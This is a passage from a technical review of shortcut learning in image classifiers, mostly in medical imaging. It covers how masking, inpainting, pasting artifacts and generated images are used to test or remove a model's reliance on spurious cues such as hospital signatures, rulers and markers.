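Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, blacked out a large square in the middle of each X-ray, which hid most of the lungs. They trained a small network to identify which of four collections the image came from. For every pair of collections, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999. They suspected contrast and image proportions were responsible, so they evened out the contrast, trimmed the images to similar proportions and repeated the test with a smaller square. The AUCs were still between 0.92 and 0.997. One collection contained only children, so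 some of the difference was anatomy rather than equipment.

Classifiers for the disease itself did about as well without lungs as with them. Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues trained a published model, COVID-Net, to distinguish COVID, other pneumonia and healthy lungs (*Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, 2021). Its accuracy was 91.0% on full images, 90.3% with the lungs cut out along their outlines and 84.7% with boxes over them. A later version scored 91.3%, 91.3% and 86.3%. The drop with boxes suggests that the outline of the lungs, or the tissue between them, supplied some of the information. Cutting out the lungs raised the share of COVID cases that the first model detected from 87% to 94%, but the test set contained only 100 COVID cases.

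The opposite approach is to keep only the lungs. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* argues that this gives more realistic scores, because the model can no longer use the margins. But *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found that training on the lung region did not help. Performance fell slightly on patients from a British hospital group, although two of the models improved slightly on patients from abroad. The paper attributes the drop to the removal of shortcuts, such as annotations outside the chest.

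Shortcuts can also survive inside the lungs, because contrast and sharpness depend on the X-ray machine and its software and affect every pixel. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) tested these two properties in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They took 46,894 X-rays with no disease, split them at random into two halves and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn nothing about COVID. Yet on COVIDx, an earlier version of which Sadre and colleagues had used, the sharpness network separated COVID from non-COVID images with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast network with 0.81. On three collections curated by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

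A COVID classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on images from the same collection and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three. A classifier trained on patients from one hospital system, with positive and negative cases from the same months, had an AUC of only 0.78 on images from that system but 0.75 to 0.79 on images from elsewhere. Collecting both classes in the same way kept performance steady across collections, which no mask could have done.

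Mixing images from different sources doesn't explain every case. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used 93,203 X-rays from a single collection, PadChest, and trained separate networks on full images, images without lungs and images with only the lungs. For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, every network had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 on images masked like its training images. For pneumonia, the AUC was at least 0.74 with boxes over the lungs.

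Some of this probably reflects who the patients were and how staff took the picture. A model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. Direction matters because hospitals often X-ray very ill patients from the front, in bed. Other cues must explain the substantial gap that remains. Some may be real signs of disease, since fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the mask. But a radiology resident who was shown images without lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present.

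### Hospital signatures

Pathology slides also carry traces of the hospital that prepared them. A laboratory cuts tissue into thin sections, stains them with two dyes and scans them, and each step varies between hospitals. The usual remedy is stain normalization, which adjusts the colours of every slide toward a common standard.

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify which hospital had submitted a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American archive. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across cancer types. After normalization it stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and method they tried, including conversion to grey. Normalization brought some colour statistics closer together but hardly changed the differences in texture.

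Patients also differ between hospitals, so a network might recognize the hospital from biology. A network given only clinical characteristics identified the hospital with an average AUC of 0.623, so those characteristics explain little. To isolate staining, the team added an artificial staining fault to some slides from one hospital. A network could identify the altered slides perfectly, and the best normalization method lowered its AUC only to 0.934.

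Knee X-rays contain similar signatures. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify which clinical centre had taken an X-ray, and it was over 95% accurate. Patients and outcomes also differed between the centres, so a model predicting outcomes could use the centre as a shortcut.

The same group then trained networks on an implausible task, predicting from knee X-rays whether patients ate refried beans or drank beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Accounting for the clinic or the maker of the X-ray machine did not solve the problem. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, says in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that a model prevented from learning one such cue "will instead learn another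 it previously ignored".

The beer result may be less absurd than it looks, because the network could have got some of its 0.73 from the patient's body rather than from the machine. Men's and women's knees differ in size, body weight also affects the image, and both sex and weight are associated with drinking habits. A signal from the body is hardly better for someone trying to clean the images, because no mask can remove the patient's sex from a picture of the bones.

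### Cues that masking and cropping create

Removing a region can also make a cue easier to use. The second half of *Mask of truth* is about glaucoma, an eye disease. Doctors diagnose it partly by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve enters the eye, with the cup, the hollow at the disc's centre. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

Sourget and colleagues tested glaucoma detection on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. The AUC was 0.68 on full images, 0.58 with the optic disc removed, 0.44 with a box over it and 0.78 with only the disc visible. Removing irrelevant background seemed to have helped the last network. The team then slightly enlarged the visible region in only the test images with glaucoma, and the AUC rose to 1.0. The network had been using the size of the hole in the mask, which the black surround made very easy to detect.

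Cropping leaves no visible hole, but it can standardize where things appear. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) studied networks that outline skin lesions. A convolutional network computes each output pixel from a small neighbourhood of input pixels. At the edge of the image, some of those neighbours don't exist, so the software usually fills in zeros, which is called zero padding. The network can use these zeros to work out how close a pixel is to the border.

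This is a problem in the 2017 ISIC dataset because, as in many medical datasets, the lesions are nearly always in the middle of the frame, so the network can learn that pixels near the border are healthy skin. To test this, Lin and colleagues cut the images into quarters, which often put part of the lesion at the edge. A network trained on the original images became less accurate toward the border and labelled hardly any edge pixels as lesion. One trained on randomly chosen quarters had no such decline. Resizing the quarters also doubled the magnification, which may have hurt the first network but wouldn't obviously cause errors at the border in particular.

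Their remedy is to crop training images at random positions, which breaks the link between the border and healthy skin. Filling the edge with mirrored or repeated pixels instead of zeros would make the border harder to recognize but wouldn't break the link.

Cropping tightly around each lesion to remove patches would strengthen this shortcut for a segmentation model. For a diagnostic classifier, magnification is probably the bigger problem. If software fits each crop to its lesion and then enlarges all the crops to the same size, small lesions will look blurrier and the hairs around them thicker. A network could infer the crop's original size from these differences, much as Sourget's network detected the size of the hole. Cutting the same margin from every image avoids this.

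### Whether a model would use what remains

A network trained on background alone can only use the background, but one trained on whole images may gain little from it, because the lesion or person may already provide the same information. If B is the background, R the removed region and Y the label, blanking experiments measure something like I(B; Y), the information about the label in the background by itself. This can differ greatly from I(B; Y | R), the information the background adds once the region is known, which is what it offers a model that sees the whole image.

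In the COCO photographs, a model predicting a person's apparent gender reached an AUC of 0.708 from the scene when a rectangle covered the person. Adding the scene to a visible person raised the AUC only from 0.927 to 0.934. For skin lesions, adding the original background raised it from 0.815 to 0.863. The larger gain makes sense because melanoma is harder to recognize than apparent gender, so a model has more use for extra cues.

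A small gain doesn't prove that a model ignores the background either. Two cues can carry the same information, and a network may rely on whichever is easier to learn. Meister and colleagues claim only that the gender cues exist, not that a model trained for another task would pick them up. The knee researchers attach the same caveat to their results.

In *Mask of truth*, networks trained on full X-rays did better on test images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, for all five conditions, which suggests that they relied heavily on the surroundings. However, an X-ray with blackened lungs still looks more like a normal X-ray than a pair of lungs on a black background does. Internal representations of full images had an average similarity of 0.90 to those of images without lungs and 0.76 to those of lung-only images, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The networks may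 therefore have done poorly on lungs alone partly because those images looked unfamiliar.

Howard and colleagues tested whether models use hospital signatures without altering any images. They trained each model twice. The first time, slides from the same hospital could appear in both the training and test data. The second time, they kept each hospital's slides together, so the model was tested only on unfamiliar hospitals and could gain nothing from recognizing a signature. Of the 56 features that the models could predict the first time, 51 became harder to predict and 20 were no longer detectable. The AUC for predicting a breast cancer patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, close to chance.

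A few of these drops may have other causes, since the method also penalizes a model for learning real biology that occurs at only one hospital. But predictions of HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment, were just as accurate at unfamiliar hospitals, so they were evidently not based on the hospital signature, even though it was present in those slides too.

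## Edited test images shown to models already trained

To find out whether a trained model relies on an artifact, researchers usually erase the artifact from a test image and see whether the prediction changes. This needs no retraining, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. However, the model may be responding to what the edit put in the artifact's place.

### What the change in prediction measures

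*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) edits photographs, runs a seal detector on them again, and summarizes the change in two ways. The flip rate is the share of images in which the detector no longer finds any seal with a confidence of at least 0.40. The confidence drop is the average fall in the detector's highest confidence, with anything below 0.40 counted as zero. Because a fall from 0.41 to 0.39 counts as 0.41, a slight disturbance from the fill can look like a large effect.

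Let f(x) be the model's score for an image with the artifact and T(x) the edited image. Let x⁰ be the picture the camera would have taken if the artifact had not been there. Then

f(x) − f(T(x)) = [f(x) − f(x⁰)] + [f(x⁰) − f(T(x))]

Testing a trained model on edited images measures only the sum of the model's reliance on the artifact and the effect of the edit's flaws, such as a strange fill, damage to nearby detail or remains of the artifact. A strange fill can make the reliance look larger than it is, while faint remains of the artifact can make it look smaller.

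*What Do They See?* (2026) uses inpainting to remove one object at a time from driving scenes. It argues that, because the fills are photorealistic, changes in a driving model's output are responses to the missing object. This assumes that the fills themselves have a negligible effect on the output. Photorealism is a good reason to prefer inpainting to covering objects with black boxes, but a network can still detect a fill that looks right to people.

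*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) uses inpainted scenes to compare people with vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The paper acknowledges that an inpainting model's characteristic way of filling holes could affect the results. The researchers therefore remade every edited scene with a GAN instead of a diffusion model, and the gap between people and models remained significant. This is a useful check on the fill, but if both tools fill the same holes, it can't rule out an effect of mask geometry.

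### Reactions to blanked-out regions

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how strongly networks react to the blanks themselves. They blacked out more and more 16×16-pixel squares in 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday pictures. The predictions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, shifted toward a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, its changed predictions were largely irrelevant to the picture.

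The predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant squares were removed first, so the loss of useful content doesn't explain the changes. A grid of black squares looks like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the pattern of the mask. Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random noise gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the bias, but blurred regions still contain some of the original information.

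This bias also undermines LIME, a tool that hides random parts of an image and scores each part by its effect on the prediction. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For the ResNet, the top-ranked regions agreed between colours little more than randomly chosen regions would, and hiding them changed predictions about as fast as hiding random ones. LIME would therefore be a poor guide to whether such a network relies on a ruler.

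A sticker covers one region rather than dozens of scattered squares, so the effect on a typical artifact test may be smaller. The closest experiment blacked out the people in 21,634 COCO photographs and checked whether a model recognised the same other objects as before. The ResNet's answers changed more than a vision transformer's.

A vision transformer divides the image into squares and processes them as a list, so a researcher can remove squares without filling them in. The transformer kept most of its predictions even when large parts of the image were missing. But the remaining squares keep their position codes, so a network could still learn to use the pattern of gaps.

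Retraining the ResNet with half the squares blacked out also reduced the bias. But the retrained network is a different model and may rely on the artifact more or less than the original did.

Retraining can also introduce the opposite error. Rong and colleagues studied attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance to a prediction. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels in CIFAR-10 images, then measured the accuracy of the original network and of networks retrained on images edited the same way. The table gives the results for one attribution method. Accuracy on unedited images was 84.5%.

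| Fill | 10% of pixels replaced, original network | 10% replaced, retrained network | 50% replaced, original network | 50% replaced, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 44.1% | 74.9% | 14.7% | 75.0% |
| Noisy average of neighbours | 67.7% | 69.7% | 45.6% | 67.5% |
| GAN | 74.5% | 74.8% | 66.6% | 70.7% |

When the same 10% of pixels were replaced with different fills, the original network's accuracy varied by 30 points. The GAN fill may have restored some of the missing content. But the constant fill restores none, and accuracy with it rose from 44.1% to 74.9% once a network had trained on such images, so much of the original drop must have occurred because the blanks were unfamiliar to the network.

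After retraining, accuracy was higher with the constant fill than with the neighbour average, probably because the network could use the geometry of the masks, which alone had been enough to classify almost 80% of the images. When half the pixels are replaced by a constant colour, those pixels seem essential judging by the original network's accuracy, but almost irrelevant judging by the retrained network's.

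The leak also made comparisons between attribution methods inconsistent. A test should rank the methods similarly whether it removes the most important or the least important pixels first. With constant fills and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings of eight methods was −0.01, compared with 0.61 with neighbour averages.

### Lesion detectors tested on marked, clean and inpainted scans

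Researchers rarely have x⁰, the same picture without the artifact. In *Blind Inpainting with Object-Aware Discrimination for Artificial Marker Removal*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) had it for thyroid ultrasound scans on which doctors had marked lesions with crosses. They trained one lesion detector on marked scans and another on clean ones, then tested both on marked scans, clean scans, and marked scans that their own network had inpainted.

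The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the lesions with fewer false alarms. The strict version used here also rewards placing boxes precisely around the lesions.

| Detector trained on | Marked scans | Clean scans | Inpainted scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked scans | 0.844 | 0.248 | 0.221 |
| Clean scans | 0.442 | 0.425 | 0.389 |

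The first detector clearly depended on the crosses. Its score fell by 0.596 on clean scans and by 0.623 on inpainted ones, so the inpainting test only slightly overstated the detector's reliance on them. On a looser measure that accepts any box overlapping the lesion by at least half, it scored 0.860 on marked scans, 0.556 on clean ones and 0.511 on inpainted ones.

The test is much less reliable for the second detector, which had not trained on crosses. Its score fell by 0.053 on inpainted scans but by only 0.017 on truly clean ones, so about two thirds of the drop came from the inpainting. Without the clean scans for comparison, the whole drop could look like mild reliance on the markers. The markers lie at the lesions, so the inpainting probably replaced some of the tissue the detector needed.

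The test set had only 69 images, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. Still, an inpainting test can evidently reveal a very strong shortcut even if it isn't accurate enough to measure a weak one.

### Edits that change more than the artifact

Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, show that an edit can badly mislead when it changes more than the artifact. They prompted OpenAI's gpt-image-1 to remove labels and other marks outside the hand from 200 X-rays of children's hands. They made three edited versions of each X-ray and ran the edited images through networks already trained to estimate bone age and sex.

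The average error in bone age rose from 6.3 to 30.1 months, and the AUC for sex fell from 0.956 to 0.704. The editor had redrawn the bones, so these changes don't show that the networks had been reading the labels. Some edited hands had fused growth plates, a sign of maturity, and the networks overestimated age by 28 months on average.

Matsuoka and colleagues describe the edits as restricted to regions outside the anatomy, but that restriction was only in the written prompt. Their mask allowed changes everywhere. Pasting the original hand back would have prevented this error, but they did not do so.

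Making several edits of each image helped expose the problem. The three versions of an X-ray should have produced nearly the same predictions, but the age estimates for each patient had an average standard deviation of 8.8 months. The predicted sex differed between versions for 29.5% of patients.

Software can also check where an edit changed the image. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a detector and a segmentation model to outline the object the editor was supposed to change. It then compares colour, edges and local structure before and after the edit, and requires enough change inside the outline and little outside it. This check would probably have caught the redrawn bones, but it can't show whether the new pixels inside the outline look natural to the model being tested.

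### Arrows erased from medical exam questions

*MedQA-MM*, from September 2026, applies the method more carefully to multiple-choice questions about medical images. Many of the images have arrows, circles or boxes that show where to look. The team found 856 cases in which such a hint pointed to a relevant finding but was not necessary to the question. They sampled 370 for editing and kept 200.

For each hint, an image editor produced five versions of a crop, and software pasted the result back only inside the mask. An automated judge compared the crops before and after editing and rejected those with leftover strokes, altered anatomy, seams or new marks. Medical experts then reviewed 46 of the edits. They judged 45 valid and had a minor concern about the other.

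Sixteen model configurations answered each original and edited question ten times. The table gives the change in accuracy for eight of these configurations. The last column gives the share of runs in which the answer was right with the hint and wrong without it, counting only runs in which the model's explanation used the hint.

| Model | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Right with the hint, wrong without it |
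|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −3.75 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −3.55 | 14.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −3.20 | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | −1.50 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.95 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.40 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.05 | 5.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.05 | 1.7% |

The average drop across all sixteen configurations was a little over one point. A drop of 3.75 points is 75 fewer correct answers out of 2,000, and a drop of 0.05 points is one fewer.

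Only the three largest drops are likely to be more than chance. The team also edited the wording of answer options in 306 questions, where the 95% intervals for single models extended about 1.5 to 4 points either side of the estimate. The image edits covered only 200 questions, so their intervals are probably no narrower.

The last column probably overstates reliance, because it counts answers that turned wrong but not those that turned right. 5.6% of GPT-5.4's hint-based answers turned wrong, but its overall accuracy hardly changed, so other answers must have turned right. The models' answers also vary from run to run, so some would have changed without any edit.

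Small drops don't prove that the models ignored the hints, either. Many medical questions can be answered without the image. Across the study's full set of 7,706 questions, open models averaged 62.6% with everything provided and 54.0% without the image, which leaves limited room for image edits to change the scores. The filled-in area might also keep the arrow's shape and still point to the finding.

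For the wording edits, the team included a control of 21 questions whose text was left unchanged, and the models' choice of the correct option barely changed. The image edits have no equivalent control. If erasing an arrow-shaped piece of ordinary tissue also lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score by three points, the editing itself would explain most of the model's apparent reliance on hints.

### Controls for an erasure test

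The most important control is to apply the same fill to images that never had the artifact. The resulting change estimates the second bracket in the equation above, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of the model's reliance on the artifact. Nauta and colleagues did this by inpainting random ellipses in patch-free skin images. The subtraction works only if the fill has about the same effect in both groups, so the control images should show similar lesions at a similar scale.

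The control fills should also match the real ones in size, shape and position. A small fill in an empty corner would be a poor control for a large one beside the lesion, because the large one is easier to detect and more likely to destroy useful detail.

A test also needs matched fills in every class, because a classifier that treats fills as a sign of a benign lesion makes mistakes only on malignant images that contain them. Copying masks from real artifacts onto images of both classes and reporting results separately for each class would reveal these mistakes.

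The remaining control is a probe, a new classifier trained to predict the label from the edited region alone, with the rest of the image blacked out. If its AUC on new images is well above 0.5, the region still contains information about the label, which could come from leftover artifact, traces of the fill or mask geometry. A second probe trained only on the black-and-white masks isolates the geometry, which can be informative by itself, as the silhouettes of people in COCO were.

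The probes also need matched fills in both classes, or the shape of the blacked-out area could reveal the label. The edited region may also include real tissue that differs between diagnoses, so a third probe should use the same areas of unedited images that never had the artifact. If the third probe does as well as the first, the fills probably don't help predict the label. A higher AUC for the first probe would mean that the edit left a usable trace, but not that the model under test uses it.

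## Spreading artifacts and fills evenly across classes

The controls for an erasure test put matching fills in every class, and a researcher can build a whole training set the same way. The artifact or fill can then stay visible, because it is equally common with every diagnosis. A researcher can paste the artifact into random images of every class, add the same fills to images whether or not they had the artifact, or vary the fills so that they share no consistent pattern.

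### Pasting artifacts at random

In *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) added artifacts rather than removing them, because removal can leave remnants or create new artifacts, even with inpainting. In about 4,000 hand-labelled skin images, black frames (dark corners and borders) appeared in 26% of images of malignant lesions and 5% of images of benign ones. Rulers appeared in 29% and 21%, respectively.

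During training, they pasted one of six frames, randomly scaled and rotated, into each image with probability p, whatever the diagnosis. In separate runs, they pasted in rulers copied from other photographs. Their main measure of bias is the share of test predictions that switched after they pasted an artifact into every image. The test frames differed from the training frames. The table compares ordinary training with p = 0.5 and gives the F1 score on the test images before pasting.

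| Network and artifact | Switched, ordinary training | Switched, random pasting | F1, ordinary training | F1, random pasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, frames | 25.6% | 0.7% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2, frames | 6.7% | 4.1% | 86.6% | 79.1% |
| Vision transformer, frames | 66.6% | 2.1% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| DenseNet121, rulers | 1.9% | 1.2% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2, rulers | 2.3% | 2.1% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
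| Vision transformer, rulers | 2.5% | 0.5% | 88.9% | 80.3% |

The method worked very well on frames for two networks. Before the treatment, a pasted frame turned two thirds of the transformer's predictions from benign to malignant. The paper calls the increase in errors negligible, but F1 fell by 7 to 9 points in two of the six rows. The results also vary erratically with p. With rulers at p = 0.75, the transformer switched 3.9% of its predictions, more than with no treatment. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

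Pasting rulers into images mostly changed predictions from malignant to benign, even though real rulers were more common beside malignant lesions. The pasted rulers may have hidden part of the lesion, in which case the changed predictions don't measure a learned shortcut.

Pasting frames at the same rate in both classes also doesn't quite balance them. At p = 0.5, frames appear in 63% of malignant images and 53% of benign ones, so they are 1.2 times as common in malignant images, down from 5 times. Frame-free images make up 37% of the malignant class and 47% of the benign class, so they are about 1.3 times as common in the benign class, and this ratio is the same for every p below 1. Setting p = 1 removes the imbalance, but then the model is never trained on an ordinary photograph without a frame.

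This assumes that the model treats pasted and real frames alike. If it can tell them apart, it can still use real frames as a sign of malignancy, because they remain five times as common in malignant images. The switch test can't detect this because it only pastes frames. Checking the model's errors on benign lesions with real frames would be more informative.

A frame is easy to paste into an image, but a chest drain has to enter the body in a plausible place and cast the right shadow. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, add the artifact's signal to training data of every class and then continue training an existing model. They can add the signal to the network's internal features instead of the pixels, using a direction found by training a linear classifier to separate the features of images with and without the artifact. This avoids having to draw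 a drain, but the direction may also include whatever tends to accompany drains.

### Matching the fills

*The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) has the cleanest test of spreading an artifact evenly across classes. It retrained a fake-speech detector that had learned to treat an audio watermark as a sign of a fake. The new training data combined the clean training set with a watermarked copy of every clip, genuine and fake, so half of each class was watermarked. The original detector flagged 58% of watermarked genuine clips as fake. After retraining, adding the watermark to genuine speech changed the false positive rate by less than one percentage point. Retraining also lowered the equal error rate on unwatermarked fakes (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common) from 31.2% to 14.4%.

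Images with erased artifacts don't allow such a neat design, because nobody has a photograph of the skin under the patch. The closest available match is to copy the real patches' masks onto the same share of malignant images, as in the earlier ISIC arithmetic, and to use the same dilation, inpainting tool and file compression for both classes.

Nauta and colleagues lost about a quarter of their malignant images in the pasting test because the lesions were too large, and someone matching fills would face the same problem. Skipping those images would leave fills mostly beside small melanomas, and moving or shrinking the masks would change their geometry.

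Leftover colour can also distinguish the classes, since a fill in an image that never had a patch can't have a blue rim. A researcher could first paste a real patch into the image and then run the entire removal pipeline, including the step that finds the mask. Incomplete masks would then leave similar traces of the patch in both classes.

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) designed their edits to avoid this problem. They started with a model that recognised 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without them. Covering only the people with grey boxes would create a new shortcut, because every grey box would appear in an image with a racket, so they also cover some rackets.

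Suppose 90 of 200 images show both a racket and a person, 90 show neither, 10 show only a racket and 10 only a person. The method takes the images with both and makes about 40 copies with a grey box over the person and 40 with a grey box over the racket. It takes the images with neither and makes 40 copies with a pasted racket and 40 with a pasted person. Each of the four groups now has 90 images, and grey boxes and pasted objects are each equally common with and without a racket.

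This depends on being able to edit the part of the image that determines its label. An editor can add or remove a racket, but turning a street into a runway or a mole into a melanoma is much harder. For such tasks, Plumb and colleagues remove the artifact wherever it occurs and add it everywhere else. They acknowledge that the grey boxes then predict the label just as well as the original object did.

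The method still helped a great deal when a model was trained to tell runways from streets, with airplanes as the shortcut. On unedited photographs weighted so that airplanes were no help, average precision, which is high when a model ranks the true positives first, rose from 48.9% to 83.2%. A model could in principle have exploited the grey boxes, but they evidently did much less damage than the airplanes had.

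On the ISIC patches, the same score rose from 71.0% to 76.4%. This is weaker evidence, because the archive has so few malignant images with patches that the test had to include edited ones. On real benign images, which give a more reliable result, the accuracy gap between those with and without patches shrank by 39%.

### Varying the fill

A model can't rely on a texture or seam that keeps changing. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) used this idea in *Cut, Paste and Learn* to train detectors for particular household objects, such as one brand of cereal. They cut the objects out of photographs and pasted them into pictures of rooms. Crude pasting left faint boundaries, and the detector learned to find those instead of the objects.

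To solve this, they produced the same scene several times, with each object in the same place but blended in differently. They then tested the detectors on real kitchen photographs, which have no seams.

| Blending in the training images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur at the edges | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which also adjusts the lighting | 58.4 |
| All methods, in different scenes | 72.4 |
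| All methods, repeated in the same scene | 73.7 |

Poisson blending alone was worse than no blending. *DeePaste* (2021), which adds inpainting as another blending method, reports that Poisson blending often hides large parts of the object. Mixing the methods beat the best single one by almost five points. In *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023), four methods together were also significantly better than any one alone, and crude pasting was worst.

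Dwibedi and colleagues gained a further 2.5 points by adding distractor objects. When seams also surround objects the detector should ignore, finding a seam isn't enough to identify a target, so the distractors partly balance the artifact across classes. Varying the artifact without balancing it doesn't have this effect, because a network with enough capacity can learn five kinds of fill if all five appear only in benign images.

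Xu and Giannarou (2024), in *Occlusion‐robust markerless surgical instrument pose estimation*, filmed surgical instruments with a dotted marker attached to get each tool's exact position and angle, then inpainted the marker. To avoid a consistent cue, they used masks of random size and moved the masks' corners within a set range in each frame, while always covering the marker.

They did not test whether a cue remained. The random masks still surround the marker's true position, so a network could use the fill to infer roughly where the marker was. The masks also came from the known pose, which the network has to predict, so the data-processing inequality doesn't rule out a leak. Average errors of 0.84 mm and 0.70 mm on two instruments don't show that the cue is gone, because the test recordings also needed the marker and presumably contain the same kind of fill. One possible check is to inpaint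 a second area elsewhere on the tool and see whether the estimated pose changes.

Noise can also make a fill unpredictable. *PCaPaint* (Lippenszky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that noise can discourage a shortcut, although its model generates tumours in prostate scans and does not clean data. An earlier diffusion model was trained to reconstruct tumours from scans whose tumour region contained a constant, but it reproduced the constant even after 200,000 training steps.

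The reason is that the filled scan gives away most of the answer. Let x₀ be the scan with the tumour, h the filled copy, and ε the noise that the network must predict in the noisy scan x = a·x₀ + b·ε, where a and b are known. The network can compute

(x − a·h) / b = ε + (a/b)·(x₀ − h)

The two scans are identical outside the hole, so this guess is exactly right everywhere except in the tumour, which is a small part of the image. Filling the hole with random noise of variance σ² adds (a/b)²·σ² to the shortcut's expected error for every masked point, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the network will stop using the shortcut.

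Noise alone made the earlier system's tumours more like the real ones. The signal-to-noise ratio inside the tumour rose from 12.4 to 16.3 decibels on one type of scan, but only from 15.6 to 16.2 on another. This probably doesn't carry over to classifiers, because a classifier only has to detect the noise, whereas a generator has to reproduce the fill pixel by pixel, which is impossible when the fill is random.

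### Adding generated images

Diffusion models can add or remove artifacts that are too complicated to paste. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) does this for pacemakers, chest drains and rulers. The method starts from a partly noised copy of the image. At each denoising step, a classifier trained to recognise the artifact steers the image toward having or not having it, while a penalty keeps the image close to the original. About halfway through, the method begins to compare the result with the original, build a mask from the differences and restore everything outside the mask.

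Weng and colleagues used the edits to measure reliance on shortcuts. When every training image with an enlarged heart also had a pacemaker, adding or removing the pacemaker changed the model's predicted probability by 0.36 on average. The change was 0.12 for a model trained on balanced data, where pacemakers didn't help predict an enlarged heart. The second model's changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so they probably came from imperfections in the edits.

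They suggest adding such images to training sets but did not try it. A generator trained on biased data might alter signs of disease along with the pacemaker. To reduce this risk, they trained the steering classifier only on diseased patients. Later work has turned to correcting models, and *RoentMod* (2025) edits chest X-rays to do this. *MedDiME* (2026) generates its edits entirely in an autoencoder's compressed space, so anyone training on them would need to encode and decode the unedited images with the same autoencoder.

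Generating whole new images is riskier still, because the generator copies the dataset's artifacts. In *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022) counted artifacts in 2,000 real images and 4,000 generated ones. The generated images came from one GAN trained on both diagnoses and two others trained on one diagnosis each. The table gives the counts per 1,000 images.

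| Source | Frames, benign | Frames, malignant | Rulers, benign | Rulers, malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 57 | 251 | 211 | 287 |
| One GAN for both diagnoses | 84 | 365 | 186 | 110 |
| Separate GANs | 78 | 381 | 94 | 41 |

They conclude that GANs amplify strong biases and weaken small ones. The counts fit this only loosely, because frames became more common in both classes and the ratio between the classes barely changed. The amplification is in how the frames look, since they were almost invisible in the generated benign images and thick and black in the malignant ones. The link between rulers and malignancy reversed instead of weakening.

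They then added 15,000 generated malignant images to the real training set and pasted frames into 7,530 test images. Switched predictions fell from 129 to 59 with images from the separate GANs but rose to 223 with images from the joint GAN. Switches caused by rulers hardly changed. The improvement is uncertain because results varied widely from one pasted frame to another and the researchers had picked the best of several mixtures.

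Their mixture also created a potential shortcut. Generated images made up 79% of the malignant class and none of the benign class, so any fingerprint of the GAN would predict cancer. With the separate GANs, F1 on real test images stayed within half a point, so the model apparently didn't depend much on that shortcut.

*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proves that adding synthetic images can't fully solve the problem if a model can tell them from real ones. Suppose most real photographs of waterbirds show water and most real photographs of landbirds show land. Adding synthetic landbirds on water can balance the totals, but a model can still use water to predict a waterbird in real images and can now use it to predict a landbird in synthetic ones. Pasting frames only into benign images would fail in the same way if a model could recognise the frames as pasted.

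They train the model on a balanced synthetic set first and then on the real images, so that training never mixes the two. This improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 20% over earlier methods. The model can relearn the original bias in the second stage, so they combine this approach with other corrections.

### Balancing one cue among several

Balancing the rulers does not remove a camera's colour cast, and can make it do more harm. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains why with a simple linear model whose cues are independent within each class. A cue that agrees with the label with probability p has strength ln(p / (1 − p)). The model adds the strengths of the cues that point to the right answer, subtracts the others, and is correct if the total is positive.

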